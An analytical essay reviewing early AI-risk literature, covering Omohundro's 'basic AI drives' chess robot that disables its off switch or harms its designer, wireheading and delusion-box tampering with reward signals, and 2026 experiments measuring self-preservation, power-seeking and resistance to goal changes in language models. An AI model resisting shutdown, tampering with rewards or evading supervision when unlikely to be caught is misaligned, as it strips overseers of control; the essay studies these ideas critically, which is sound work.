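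Müller's deeper worry was that proposals to make a superintelligence friendly, to confine it, or to trust it to be good all assume that it will be an agent with goals, rather like a human being. He thought that the classic critics of AI, such as Dreyfus and the philosopher John Searle, and more recent research on how minds depend on bodies, gave reasons to doubt that AI would develop this way. He also asked whether anything can have goals, as opposed to a mere utility function, without being able to feel pleasure and pain. If nothing can, people would have moral duties towards any AI that had goals.

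The point about feeling does little to weaken the papers on risk, because the danger they describe depends on behaviour. A program that breaks into computers to win at chess does the same harm whether or not it feels anything about winning. The doubt about direction is more serious, because if advanced AI does not act as though it were maximising something, much of the issue's analysis does not apply to it.

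Müller also feared that the authors' efforts might look "more like theological speculation than like science or analytic philosophy", since they were trying to identify the risks of a technology without knowing what form it would take, when it would arrive or how fast it would develop. Intelligence, he wrote, is surely not a single measurable quantity, so calling a system "intelligent" reveals little about it. And if the system were far more intelligent than people, they might remain unable to understand or control its behavior, however much they knew about it. He admitted that this last step needs clarification, and it seems too quick. A weak chess player can't foresee a grandmaster's moves but can safely predict who will win, and knows that taking away all the grandmaster's pieces would prevent that win.

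Müller justified the research by comparing the risk to a plane that has a 3% chance of crashing, but this comparison leaves out how much the research would help. About 7.2 billion people were alive in 2014, so a 3% chance of extinction amounts to 216 million expected deaths, without counting future generations. Research that removed a thousandth of that risk would save 216,000 lives on average. If superintelligence is bound to be uncontrollable, research on controlling it would save nobody. But if there is even a one-in-ten chance that it can be controlled, the research would still save an expected 21,600 lives. On these assumptions, Müller's argument holds despite his own doubts about whether the research can succeed.

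The argument is more vulnerable at the 3% itself. Anyone can assign 3% to an imagined catastrophe and conclude by the same arithmetic that it needs research, which makes the resemblance to theology hard to dismiss. Müller offered 3% only as an example of a fairly small possibility. The one estimate he cited came from a survey he had conducted with Bostrom, in which technical experts thought it more likely than not that machines would surpass people in nearly all respects by 2050. That estimate concerns when such machines will arrive, not how likely they are to cause disaster. On whether to trust the forecast, Müller referred readers to the paper by Armstrong and colleagues, who found that experts are poor at predicting when AI will arrive. The case for research therefore needs an independent argument that advanced AI is likely to be dangerous, which Omohundro tries to supply in his paper.

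### The 2016 book

The issue had so many readers that its publisher suggested turning it into a book. *Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) reprints the nine papers with an updated editorial and two new chapters, by Daniel Dewey and Mark Bishop. In the editorial, Müller (2016) calls the book the first edited volume on the risks of AI, although *Singularity Hypotheses* had already covered some of the same ground. The subject had become much better known in the meantime. Bostrom had published *Superintelligence*, and the physicist Stephen Hawking and the AI researcher Stuart Russell had issued warnings in the press. The current and past presidents of the main academic AI association replied that doomsday scenarios belonged more to science fiction than to science, but still urged their colleagues to study the risks.

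In *Long-term strategies for ending existential risk from fast takeoff*, Dewey (2015), a researcher at FHI, accepts that an intelligence explosion could be fast and asks how humanity might get through the dangerous period. Dewey starts from the observation that if every AI project carries some risk of catastrophe, the chance of survival shrinks exponentially until something ends the risk. If each project carried a constant, independent 2% risk, humanity would have an 82% chance of surviving ten projects, a 36% chance of surviving fifty and a 13% chance of surviving a hundred.

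Those figures depend on the risk staying the same from project to project. If developers learned from each project and halved the risk every time, from 2% to 1% to 0.5% and so on, the chance of surviving any number of projects would never fall below about 96%. But a robust solution to the control problem is an extra task on top of building the AI, and Dewey raised the possibility that many projects would be unable or unwilling to pay for it, which would make such smooth progress less likely. He also thought that any workable strategy would have to withstand government involvement, such as regulation or nationalisation.

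Dewey found four kinds of strategy that could plausibly end the period of risk: international coordination by governments, a "sovereign" AI that acts on its own authority to prevent disaster, a group of people using a powerful AI to do the same, and some other technology that gives its owners a decisive advantage. All but the first would probably leave one group or machine with enormous power over everybody else, which is itself a serious risk. In his slides from May 2014, *What could we do about intelligence explosion?* (Dewey, 2014), he had judged that a complete solution was probably too hard to plan with the information then available. He recommended incremental work so that people in the future would know more about the risks and coordinate better. His model was climate science, where part-time academic work had mattered early on and the whole process could take decades or centuries.

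Bishop, a professor of cognitive computing at Goldsmiths in London, had chaired the AISB, a British AI society that PhilEvents' *Impacts and Risks of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI IMPACTS 2012)* lists among the sponsors of the Oxford conference. He rejected the premise that machines would overtake people, arguing in *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI* that computers lack consciousness, understanding and mathematical insight, and that a "humanity gap" will therefore always separate them from human minds.

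Bishop's argument about consciousness, which he calls "Dancing with Pixies", works by reducing the opposite view to absurdity. A program that runs on a fixed input passes through a fixed sequence of states. A cup of tea also passes through a sequence of states as it cools, and one can match the two sequences step by step. If going through the program's states were enough for consciousness, the tea would be conscious too, and so would everything else. The usual reply is that a computer would have passed through different states if its input had been different, but the tea might not have changed to match. The critics Bishop mentions include Chalmers.

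Bishop based his argument about understanding on Searle's Chinese room. Searle imagined following a program's instructions so well that he could answer questions in Chinese without understanding a word. Bishop's argument about mathematical insight relied on the physicist Roger Penrose's argument from Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Penrose held that human mathematicians can nevertheless see that some of these statements are true.

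Even if all three arguments were sound, they would do little to show that AI is safe. Searle assumes a program that converses perfectly and denies only that it understands. Penrose's argument does concern ability, but a machine could fail to prove one peculiar statement about itself and still outdo people at engineering or strategy. Bishop also asks why a robot without goals of its own would try to subjugate humanity unless somebody had programmed it to. In the same book, Omohundro argues that a harmless goal supplied by a designer can be enough, but Bishop does not discuss this argument.

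Bishop did see dangers in AI, however. He served on a committee that campaigned for arms control of robots, and he doubted that autonomous weapons could tell combatants from civilians or judge whether a response was proportionate. He feared what he called "artificial stupidity", in which poorly designed systems interact and escalate a situation before anyone can intervene. In April 2011, two automated pricing programs on Amazon had reacted to each other until an out-of-print book about flies cost almost $23.7 million. Bishop imagined armed robots on both sides of the Korean border similarly escalating a minor incursion into a nuclear confrontation. The Amazon example also supports the side he was arguing against, since the programs produced a result nobody wanted without consciousness or goals of their own.

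Müller thought the two new chapters showed a divide opening between a "normal ethics" side and an "existential risks" side. He complained that the existential risks side had dismissed the old questions about consciousness and meaning in a footnote and ignored research on the role of the body. Against the normal ethics side, he thought it just as unlikely that AI's successes had nothing to teach about its future. "We need to talk", he wrote. Bishop does not fit neatly on the normal ethics side, though, because he too called AI an existential threat. He and Dewey disagreed mainly about whether the threat would come from machines that were too capable or not capable enough.

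## Why did the authors expect AGI to be dangerous, and how well could they predict it?

Müller's plane comparison needed an independent reason to think that advanced AI is dangerous. Omohundro offers one in the issue's first paper, *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good*. He argues that designers will build machines that act more or less rationally, and that rational machines will protect themselves and gather resources unless somebody designs them very carefully. Much of the text also appears in a series of posts on his website, ending with *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward* (Omohundro, 2013).

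### Why designers would build rational machines

Omohundro starts with speed, since a system that waits for human approval can act no faster than a person. That delay loses money in high-frequency trading and may lead to deaths in missile defence. He cites a 2010 report in which the US Air Force predicted that people would be the weakest link in many military systems by 2030. Businesses also have a commercial motive, because a web business run entirely by software is cheap to copy, unlike one that depends on staff.

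His example of the next step is the software that controls Iron Dome, Israel's missile defence system. "Prevent harm" is too vague a goal for it, because each interception uses two $50,000 missiles, some interceptions fail, and many incoming rockets are heading for empty fields. The software has to weigh the cost of firing against the expected damage. Suppose interception works 90% of the time. A rocket with a 1% chance of doing $2 million of damage represents an expected loss of $20,000, so it isn't worth $100,000 to stop. If the chance is 20%, the expected loss is $400,000 and firing would prevent $360,000 of it, so the system should fire.

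Economists have shown that an agent whose choices fit no utility function must sometimes act inconsistently, which lets others exploit it. For example, an agent that prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea would pay a penny for each swap and keep trading the same three drinks until it ran out of money. Omohundro expects the designers of important systems, such as missile defence, to avoid this weakness by aiming for machines that maximise expected utility.

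He writes the ideal as a formula. Over N moments, the system receives inputs S₁ to S_N and takes actions A₁ to A_N. At each moment it chooses the action that maximises

Σ U(S₁, …, S_N) × P(S₁, …, S_N | A₁, …, A_N)

where U is the utility of a whole sequence of inputs, P is the probability of that sequence given the actions, and the sum covers every input still to come. The formula assumes that the system's later actions will be rational too. AIXI follows the same pattern, with total reward as the utility and probabilities that favour short programs.

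This calculation is practical only over a few time steps. With ten possible inputs, ten possible actions and ten time steps, the obvious method takes about 10²¹ operations, or more than 30,000 years at a billion operations a second, so real systems have to approximate. Omohundro expected that as computing power grew, the best approximations would progress from reflexes to learning, then deliberation, then self-improvement. He warned that a system too weak to act on a harmful aim would still try to become strong enough.

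The Iron Dome example is poor evidence for his conclusion. The software weighs rockets against interceptors, and its calculation doesn't include its own survival. Competition gives designers a reason to make a system's trade-offs consistent within one task, but it takes a further argument to show that this would lead to a machine that plans around everything that could affect the task, including the people in charge of it. Such a machine is not far-fetched, since companies now sell general-purpose agents that plan and carry out long tasks.

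### The chess robot

Omohundro imagines a robot whose utility function rewards only winning as many games of chess as possible against good players. The robot can't win games if it is unplugged, so it develops a subgoal of preventing that. If it expects the roboticist to keep trying to unplug it, it develops another subgoal of permanently stopping the roboticist, and its utility function doesn't penalize murder as a way to do so. The publisher's press release, *Preventing AI from developing anti-social and potentially harmful behaviour* (2014), led with this example.

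Suppose the robot expects 10,000 wins if it stays on and thinks there is a 50% chance that somebody is about to switch it off. Doing nothing is then worth 5,000 wins. Disabling the switch takes as long as playing five games, so it is worth 9,995 wins. But if there is a 60% chance that people will notice the tampering and shut the robot down at once, the attempt is worth only 3,998 wins, and the robot leaves the switch alone. Omohundro's "drives" therefore depend on calculations that can favor either choice. He calls them tendencies that a system will act on unless something explicitly contradicts them. Supervision deters this robot only as long as people are likely to catch it, and catching robots becomes harder as they become more capable.

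Omohundro derives the other drives by similar reasoning and compares the resulting robot to a paranoid sociopath fixated on chess. Most of these drives reappear in Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis. The robot would store copies of its data in several places. It would resist anyone who tried to make it play checkers as well, because that would leave less time for chess. Robbing a bank would serve its goal, because it could spend the money on chess books and tutors. It would make its search methods more efficient, since it would do the work once and benefit from then on, and it would eventually redesign itself altogether.

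Omohundro allows some exceptions. A bankrupt system might accept payment to add a marketer's products to its goals, and a defeated one might agree to new goals to avoid destruction. A system whose only goal was to turn itself off would not protect itself, but he dismisses such goals on his website, Self-Aware Systems, as irrelevant to most real systems.

His slides for a 2011 talk, Self-Aware Systems' *Design principles for safe AGI*, present resistance to shutdown and the pursuit of resources as theorems. He lists among his assumptions that the system's mind lies outside its environment, but a robot that people can unplug is plainly part of its environment. AIXI makes the same flawed assumption. Benson-Tilsen and Soares, two researchers connected with MIRI, found the arguments intuitively compelling but "primarily philosophical", and set out to build a formal model of them in *Formalizing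 Convergent Instrumental Goals*.

### Which goals cause harm

Omohundro claims that most simple utility functions lead to harmful behaviour. The chess robot shows why, since a simple function leaves out nearly everything that people care about. He ranks harmful systems from bad to worse:

| Category | What makes the system harmful |
|---|---|
| Sloppy | Its designers meant it to be safe but made mistakes |
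| Simplistic | Its goal is harmless but has harmful side effects |
| Greedy | It gains utility by controlling as much matter and energy as possible |
| Destructive | It gains utility by using up energy as fast as possible |
| Murderous | It gains utility by destroying other systems |
| Sadistic | It gains utility by thwarting other systems' goals |
| Sadoprolific | It gains utility by creating as many other systems as possible and thwarting them |

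Well-meaning designers can build the sloppy and simplistic kinds of harmful system that Omohundro describes, but most of the other kinds would probably need a malicious designer. He feared that once designs for powerful systems were widely available, anybody could make a safe system murderous with a small change to its utility function. Today's language models have no separate utility function to edit, though further training can change how they behave.

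Omohundro compared harmful systems to forest fires, which people can stop easily at the start but hardly at all once they have spread. Safety rules would slow down the systems defending against harmful ones, so the defenders would need more resources to match them. Omohundro did not know how much more, and he thought that a weaker system might hold out against a stronger one for a long time. Bostrom pointed out to him that people might bargain with a destructive system by offering it a better chance of destroying some things if it left a protected zone alone.

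### The scaffolding strategy

Ordinary software is not reliable enough for this kind of work. In 1996 a $500 million Ariane 5 rocket exploded shortly after take-off because its software tried to convert a 64-bit number into a 16-bit one, which can't hold anything above 32,767. Omohundro wanted engineers to use formal methods, which means describing the hardware and the programming environment in precise logic and then proving that a program running there can never break a stated rule. Such a proof covers every possible case, including those that nobody has tested. A program that adds two 64-bit numbers, for example, has 2¹²⁸ possible pairs of inputs, far more than anybody could test.

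The earliest systems would have to run only on specified hardware, use only specified resources, shut down reliably under specified conditions, and improve themselves only in ways that preserved these rules. They would also have to shut down if anything in their surroundings moved outside narrow limits. If the rules held, such a system could not seek more resources, whatever its utility function.

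People would then use these limited systems to build less limited ones. Omohundro calls this the Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy, after the wooden frames that ancient builders put under a stone arch until it could stand by itself. The early systems would help model human values and forms of government, and would prove that their more powerful successors were safe. People would not have to trust the system that found a proof, because they could check the proof with a program short enough to inspect. This probably avoids part of the difficulty that Yampolskiy and Fox saw in Löb's theorem, since no machine has to verify its own reasoning.

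Omohundro acknowledged that a proof about a machine is only as good as its model of that machine. Researchers had recently shown that one virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) could steal a decryption key from another on the same hardware by monitoring a piece of memory that both used. A system with a reason to break its rules would search for gaps like this between model and reality. He therefore wanted systems whose utility functions also favoured obeying the rules. The proofs would still be needed, because a system might misunderstand what its designers meant by a rule. Proofs about physical machines can at best show that failure is very unlikely, since a cosmic ray can flip a bit in any computer's memory.

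Any remaining risk accumulates across the stages. If each of twenty stages has an independent 1% chance of relying on a wrong model, the chance that all of them are sound is about 82%. The strategy also takes time, so a developer who skips the proofs will finish sooner, and Omohundro opens his paper with the arms races that reward speed.

Omohundro returned to the idea in 2023 with the physicist Max Tegmark, in *Provably Safe Systems*. They proposed that AI should do the hardest parts, by extracting what a neural network has learned, rewriting it as ordinary code and proving that the code meets human requirements. Special hardware would run only programs that came with a valid proof. In 2024 both men co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* with a larger group. It divides the task among a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that shows the AI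 meets the specification within the model.

Critics answer that such proofs describe only the model, not the world. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that nobody has models of biology or society detailed enough to prove theorems about the most serious threats, or could measure the starting conditions well enough to apply such theorems. AI has since made proofs much easier to find, and in 2026 AI systems produced computer-checked proofs of several famous conjectures. But a proof checker cannot verify that a definition of harm is the right one, so Dickson's objection still holds against the promise of general safety. It is much weaker against proofs about software alone, such as which machines a program can run on, and these are close to what Omohundro wanted from his first systems.

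### How good are predictions about AI?

Omohundro was making a prediction, and Armstrong and colleagues wanted better ways to judge predictions like his. They count any claim about future AI that could turn out to be false, and they recognise four types:

- **Timelines and outcomes** give dates, such as a machine passing the Turing test by 2000.
- **Scenarios** say what would follow from some event, such as mass unemployment if human-level AI were cheap and easy to copy.
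- **Plans** say that a method will work, for instance that people can build an AI by scanning a brain and simulating it.
- **Issues and metastatements** are general claims about AI, including Omohundro's claim about drives.

They also ask whether a prediction rests on a causal model, an extrapolated trend, a comparison with similar cases (the "outside view"), a philosophical argument, or someone's judgement, expert or not.

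Their method is to extract a testable claim and then look for hidden assumptions. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem that AI is impossible, but the testable part of his argument is only that self-reference will cause problems for advanced AI. The three authors devised a "counterfactual resiliency check" for trends, which tests whether a trend would have survived if history had gone slightly differently. Hanson had predicted the next technological revolution from the timing of earlier ones, such as farming and industry. His model fails the check because a different climate or less coal could easily have changed those dates. Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, passes because it is hard to think of a small change that would have stopped it. The check depends on the user's sense of what could have happened, so it is better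 at exposing assumptions than at refuting them.

Expert judgement tends to be good when a task is repetitive and feedback comes quickly, but forecasting AGI meets neither condition. Two researchers at MIRI collected 257 predictions about AI from 1950 to 2012, of which 95 gave a timeline for its development. Excluding dates after 2100, the experts' predictions had a standard deviation of 26 years and the non-experts' 27, so expertise made no visible difference. More than a third of all the predictions put AI 15 to 25 years away, and those that had already failed showed the same pattern.

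Armstrong and colleagues thought people can schedule "grind", meaning hard work on a problem they know how to solve, much better than they can schedule "insight". Their example of a problem that needs insight was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians had failed to prove since the nineteenth century. If building AGI needs insights of that kind, they argued, forecasts of its date should have much wider margins of error.

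Armstrong and colleagues then applied their tools to five famous cases, beginning with the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave AI its name. The organisers expected ten people to make a significant advance in two months on problems such as getting machines to use language, form concepts and improve themselves. They included Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, and had divided the work sensibly. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that this would have looked like the most reliable forecast available, but that it was badly wrong. The organisers understood ideas such as "concept" informally and assumed they could easily formalise them. In 2014, Armstrong and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet accomplished the tasks on the list. AI systems now do most of them, about seventy years after the proposal.

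Dreyfus criticized AI research in *Alchemy and AI* (1965) as an outsider with no training in the field. He predicted that early successes would give way to unexpected difficulties, and he correctly identified several, including ambiguous language and the importance of context. Armstrong and colleagues find this remarkably prescient, but think he went too far in suggesting that digital computers might be near their limit and that the long-term future lay with other kinds of machine. Chess programs had already undermined that claim by 2014, and later language models, which also run on digital computers, refute it.

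Searle's Chinese room argument sets no limit on what a machine can do, so Armstrong and colleagues looked for predictions in the intuitions behind it. They found three: that philosophical progress on meaning would help AI designers, that programs which shuffle labelled symbols would fail, and that brain-like components would work better than attempts to copy the mind's functions in software. They judged the first two correct and thought it too early to judge the third. The decline of symbolic AI supports the second prediction but does not clearly support the first, since the systems that replaced symbolic AI learn from data and draw little on philosophy. The third now looks doubtful, because today's neural networks are only loosely modelled on the brain and are still software.

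Kurzweil's predictions provided the best data. Armstrong and two colleagues broke the predictions for 2009 in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* into 172 statements. Nine volunteers made 531 assessments, taking the statements in random order and counting anything that had come true by 2011. They rated 27% true, 15% weakly true, 14% weakly false and 32% false, and could not classify 11%. Armstrong and his colleagues found the combined 42% for true and weakly true impressive for such specific claims, although they had no other forecaster's score to compare it with. Kurzweil credited himself with 102 correct predictions out of 108 in one review and 127 out of 147 in another. Armstrong and his colleagues concluded that Kurzweil's model of exponential growth in computing deserved more trust than his judgement. They rejected his wider "Law of Accelerating Returns", which is supposed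 to cover biological evolution too, as little more than a literary device.

### The forecasts compared with 2026

Two other forecasts in the 2014 issue can now be checked against more than a decade of evidence. Ted Goertzel compared six applied fields, including heart pacemakers, self-driving cars, computer trading and socialist economic planning. In his abstract (available from the Lifeboat Foundation as *The path to more general artificial intelligence*), he argues that the next period will require a merger of narrow and "strong" AI, as programmers try to build software agents that act independently in complex environments. In his editorial, *Risks of general artificial intelligence*, Müller gives this period as at least the next decade and more likely the next 25 years.

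Goertzel was right about the direction. In late 2026, general-purpose models write software, prove theorems and carry out long tasks as agents. He also named two of the causes, growing computer power and data streams. He was less accurate about how this would happen, since the general systems came mostly from training ever larger neural networks and much less from combining two traditions. His claim also fails one of Armstrong and colleagues' tests, because "increasingly dependent" has no threshold and almost any progress towards general AI would have confirmed it.

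The other forecast is the survey that Müller cites for better than even odds by 2050. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked when there would be a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". This is a lower bar than the one in Müller's editorial, which describes a machine that surpasses people in nearly all respects. They invited 549 people from four groups and got 170 responses, or 31%:

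| Group | Responses | Median year for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI conference, 2011 | 43 of 88 | 2048 |
| AGI conferences in Oxford, 2012 | 72 of 111 | 2040 |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2050 |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 |

People who had attended the AGI conferences gave 42% of the responses, which made the overall median earlier. Some sceptics did not take part. Dreyfus told the organisers that he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire". Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, considers the most-cited group the only sample among the surveys it reviewed that avoids three common flaws, including the lack of an objective rule for choosing participants. But only 29 of that group replied. When researchers asked experts a similar question in 2016, the median was later, at 2057,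 according to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*.

Progress since then makes all these dates look too late, at least for work done at a computer. AI agents now often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Whether they meet the survey's definition depends on what "most human professions" means, which Müller and Bostrom admitted they should have specified. Omohundro came closer when he forecast in 2013 that there would be very powerful autonomous systems "within the next decade or so", though one success is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill.

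Survey respondents also estimated the risk of harm, a result that Müller's editorial omits. On average, they gave an 18% chance that the long-run effect on humanity would be extremely bad, an "existential catastrophe". The average was 24% in the AGI group and 8% among the most-cited authors. Even the lowest group average, 6%, is twice the 3% that Müller used in his plane example. But these are guesses about a unique event, made without feedback, and Armstrong and colleagues expect experts to predict badly under those conditions.

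### Do real systems have the drives?

The fifth case study is *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), in which Omohundro first presented his argument. Armstrong and colleagues consider it nearly certain that an AI of almost any design *could* develop the drives. They argue that the stronger claim, that it very probably *would*, depends on assumptions he had not defended.

Human beings are their counterexample, since many people turn down powerful careers and some deliberately avoid becoming more rational. Omohundro therefore has to assume either that AIs will have different motives from these people, or that these people would develop the drives if they became superintelligent. He had also argued in 2008 that an AI would turn itself into a utility maximiser to avoid exploitation. But an agent with circular preferences among tea, coffee and juice loses its money only if somebody keeps offering it paid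 swaps. People have inconsistent preferences too, and mostly lose small sums on things like extended warranties. An agent that wasn't sure of its own values might think it too dangerous to become a utility maximiser, because a utility maximiser will sacrifice anything outside its utility function for the smallest gain within it.

Another problem is that any behaviour maximises some utility function. Even a machine that does nothing forever maximises a function that rewards doing nothing. To predict danger, Omohundro must also assume that real AIs will have fairly simple goals and pursue them almost regardless of the consequences. His 2014 paper partly avoids the objection about exploitation, because in it the designers make the machine rational, but it does not answer the other two objections. Armstrong and colleagues still recommend his argument as a simplified model, like supply and demand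 curves in economics, and suggest that designers explain where their systems depart from it.

They add that critics had often proposed easy solutions to the danger, and that proponents had found a flaw in every one. This is weak support, because the people judging the solutions already believed in the danger. Later work has not settled whether AGI would be dangerous or only could be. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that the case for an existential threat needs a strong version of the instrumental convergence thesis, and that neither the informal arguments nor the mathematical theorems about power-seeking establish it.

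Researchers can now also look for the drives in working systems. They typically give a language model a task and tools in a test environment, introduce a shutdown or rule that would interfere with the task, and record what the model does. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews two prominent studies and finds weak evidence of self-preservation in both. One tested 16 models in crises where a harmful act was the only way to keep pursuing the goal, so the models may just have been solving the immediate problem. Neither study looked for slower or better hidden behavior, such as gathering resources over a long period.

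The behaviour is less common in more realistic tests. In *Instrumental Choices* (2026), ten models sometimes broke users' instructions to finish a task, but this was relatively rare across 1,680 trials and did not necessarily involve any plan against people. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm and Wei (2026) gave seven leading models the job of running a computer system. Over 2,800 tasks, they estimated the rate of power-seeking at between zero and about 5%, depending on the model. Their method detected power-seeking every time they told models to seek power, so the low rates are probably not due to an insensitive test. They report resistance to goal changes as a separate and more common failure. Omohundro counts this resistance as a drive too, since his chess robot refuses to learn checkers, so the results support his theory somewhat more than the power-seeking rates alone suggest.

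Rare behaviour can still matter at scale. If a model interfered with its supervisors in one task out of 10,000, a million tasks a day would produce a hundred incidents a day. Omohundro's argument also implies that the drives should strengthen as systems get better at pursuing goals, but the evidence for this is mixed. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, tested the OLMo-3 model at several points during training that rewarded answers a program could check. The rate of behaviour such as self-preservation and resource-seeking rose from 25.0% before this training to 46.1% after about 200 steps, then fell to 11.8% by the end. The drives in this model therefore strengthened and then weakened as training continued, which a theory based only on rationality does not predict.

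## Would an intelligent agent tamper with its own reward?

Omohundro's chess robot would stop people from changing its goal, but it might cheat. If it keeps its number of wins in a counter, it could raise the counter without playing. Researchers call this wireheading, after a 1950s experiment in which James Olds and Peter Milner let rats press a lever that stimulated the reward centre of their brains. In his paper for the JETAI issue, *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, Yampolskiy reports that the rats lost all interest in food, water and sleep and eventually died. A machine that did the same would be useless, and it could also be dangerous if it defended its source of reward.

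Yampolskiy considered the problem unsolved. The main case against his view had already appeared in JAGI, the journal of the Artificial General Intelligence Society. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012), the opening paper of the May 2012 issue, Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin argued that designers can build agents that do not want to deceive themselves.

### The delusion box

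Hibbard was answering papers from the 2011 AGI conference in California. In *Learning What to Value*, Dewey (2011) argued that a reinforcement learning agent will rearrange its surroundings to obtain reward, whether or not it does what its designers wanted. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, focused on an agent that alters its own observations. According to the LessWrong article *Delusion Box*, Eliezer Yudkowsky had already argued before these papers that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel.

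The delusion box stands for anything that lets an agent change its inputs before they reach it, such as a photograph taped over a camera. At each step the agent chooses an ordinary action and a small program, d. The world produces an observation, d transforms it, and the agent receives only the result. At the start, d leaves its input unchanged.

Suppose a cleaning robot receives a reward between 0 and 1 every hour, and honest cleaning earns 0.6 on average. The robot thinks there is a probability P that it can rewrite its reward signal. If it can, tampering earns the maximum reward of 1 every hour, so tampering is worth at least P. Ring and Orseau generously assume that honest cleaning might earn the maximum if tampering is impossible. Honest cleaning is then worth at most 0.6 × P + 1 × (1 − P), or 1 − 0.4P.

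- If P is 0.5, tampering is worth at least 0.5 and cleaning at most 0.8.
- If P is 0.8, tampering is worth at least 0.8 and cleaning at most 0.68.

The two values are equal at P = 1/(2 − 0.6), or about 0.71, so the robot will tamper by the time it is 71% sure that the trick works. If the reward for honest work were 0.9, the threshold would rise to 0.91. A higher reward for honest work delays the tampering but cannot prevent it unless that reward is always the maximum, because the threshold otherwise stays below 1. The argument depends on the robot exploring enough to become nearly certain, and on nobody punishing it for trying.

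Ring and Orseau conclude that two other kinds of agent would also use the box. One has a goal that it recognises purely from its observations, so it programs the box to display the shortest sequence that counts as success. The other tries to predict its next input, so it makes the box produce something monotonous. Both can then no longer observe their real surroundings. The reinforcement learner needs to fake only its reward, so it can still observe everything else and is better able to defend its position.

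Only an agent that seeks knowledge avoids the box, because it can't learn much from a box that follows the agent's own program. Ring and Orseau conclude that such an agent may be the best basis for an AGI. This is a strange recommendation from a safety standpoint, since an agent that values only learning has no reason to care what its experiments do to people. Hibbard made the more practical objection that people want machines for many purposes, and very few of those involve gathering knowledge for its own sake.

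In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau also let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code. In the simple case they consider, the only possible change turns the agent into a "simpleton" that always gives itself zero. The reinforcement learner then gets full reward for exactly as long as its code stays intact, so it behaves like an agent whose only aim is to survive. This connects wireheading with Omohundro's drives, because the agent would have reason to protect itself, unlike a rat that neglects its safety to press a lever. Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" backed by "arguments", not theorems, and the survival result depends on the special case.

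### Hibbard's answer

Hibbard began with the example of his dogs, which he couldn't see or hear as he wrote. He was satisfied to believe they were resting in the kitchen because he cared about the dogs rather than his perception of them. He wanted to give machines the same kind of motive by basing utility on a model of the world instead of on observations.

The agent first infers the model. Let h be its history of actions and observations so far, and let q be a program that might describe the world. The agent picks

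λ(h) = the q that maximises P(h | q) × ρ(q)

where P(h | q) is the probability that q would produce that history, and ρ(q) is the program's prior probability, which halves with every extra bit of length. In Hibbard's own illustration, a program outputs 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, so it produces the observations 1, 0, 1 with probability 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. A program that tosses a fair coin produces them with probability 0.125. If the coin program is one bit shorter, its prior is twice as high and the agent chooses it. After ten observations that include eight 1s, the probabilities are about 0.0067 and 0.0010, and the agent switches to the longer program.

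The agent then computes utility from the chosen model, q₀:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q₀) × u(h, z)

Here z is a possible history of the model's hidden states, which the agent can't observe directly, and the sum covers all such histories. The agent estimates how probable each history is and averages their utilities, weighted by those probabilities.

Hibbard supported the proposal with two small examples rather than a general proof. A robot that controls the heating in a house illustrates the reasoning. The robot scores 1 for each hour the heating is on while somebody is home, or off while the house is empty. Every hour, the house has a 10% chance of changing from occupied to empty or back. With a working camera, the robot detects the latest state and sets the heating correctly 90% of the time.

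Now suppose the robot can tape a photograph of an occupied room over the camera. If its utility depends on whether the heating matches the *picture*, it can leave the heating on and score a perfect 1 every hour, which beats 0.9. But if its utility depends on whether the heating matches the *house*, it leaves the camera alone. It would remember putting the photograph there, so its model would treat the picture as uninformative, and its chance of being right would fall from 90% in the first hour to 82%, then 76% and eventually 50%.

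The robot's memory of its own action is essential to this result. *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, Hibbard's prize-winning paper from Oxford, also gives this as the reason that his examples do not contradict Ring and Orseau. Their self-deluding agents compute utility from observations alone, so they cannot take into account that the observations have become worthless. Hibbard also noted that if the occupants followed a fixed timetable that the robot had learned perfectly, watching them would add nothing to its score and it would have no reason to protect the camera. It would also gain nothing by covering the camera, so this limit is less serious than it sounds, unless the timetable changed and the robot failed to notice.

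The same reasoning covers an agent that can rewrite its utility function. Suppose the robot could replace its function with one that awards 1 for doing nothing. It judges this plan by its current function and foresees that the altered robot would neglect the heating and be right only about half the time. It declines because that is worse than 90%. Hibbard proved a result of this kind under what he called usual assumptions. Dewey reasoned similarly, in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, and added that evidence of tampering with a sensor would appear in the agent's history and make the sensor's reports count for less.

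### What the answer assumes

Designers must write a utility function that refers to things in the world before the agent has learned what the world contains. Hibbard distinguished three situations. In chess, designers know the whole environment and can program the model in advance. If they know nothing about the environment, his method is impossible. Designers know the physical world only in part, so he suggested giving the agent specifications to match against whatever model it learns. The specifications for a particular person might include a name, an address, a physical description and photographs.

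Hibbard acknowledged that a specification may match nothing in the model, in which case the agent fails or keeps searching. A false match would be worse, because there would be no sign that something had gone wrong. For example, specifications for a smiling person might match a portrait, and the agent would then look after the portrait. Hibbard also proposed that the agent start with a temporary utility function that encourages it to explore, and switch to the permanent one once its model predicts well. But good predictions don't guarantee that the model represents people in a form that the specifications can match.

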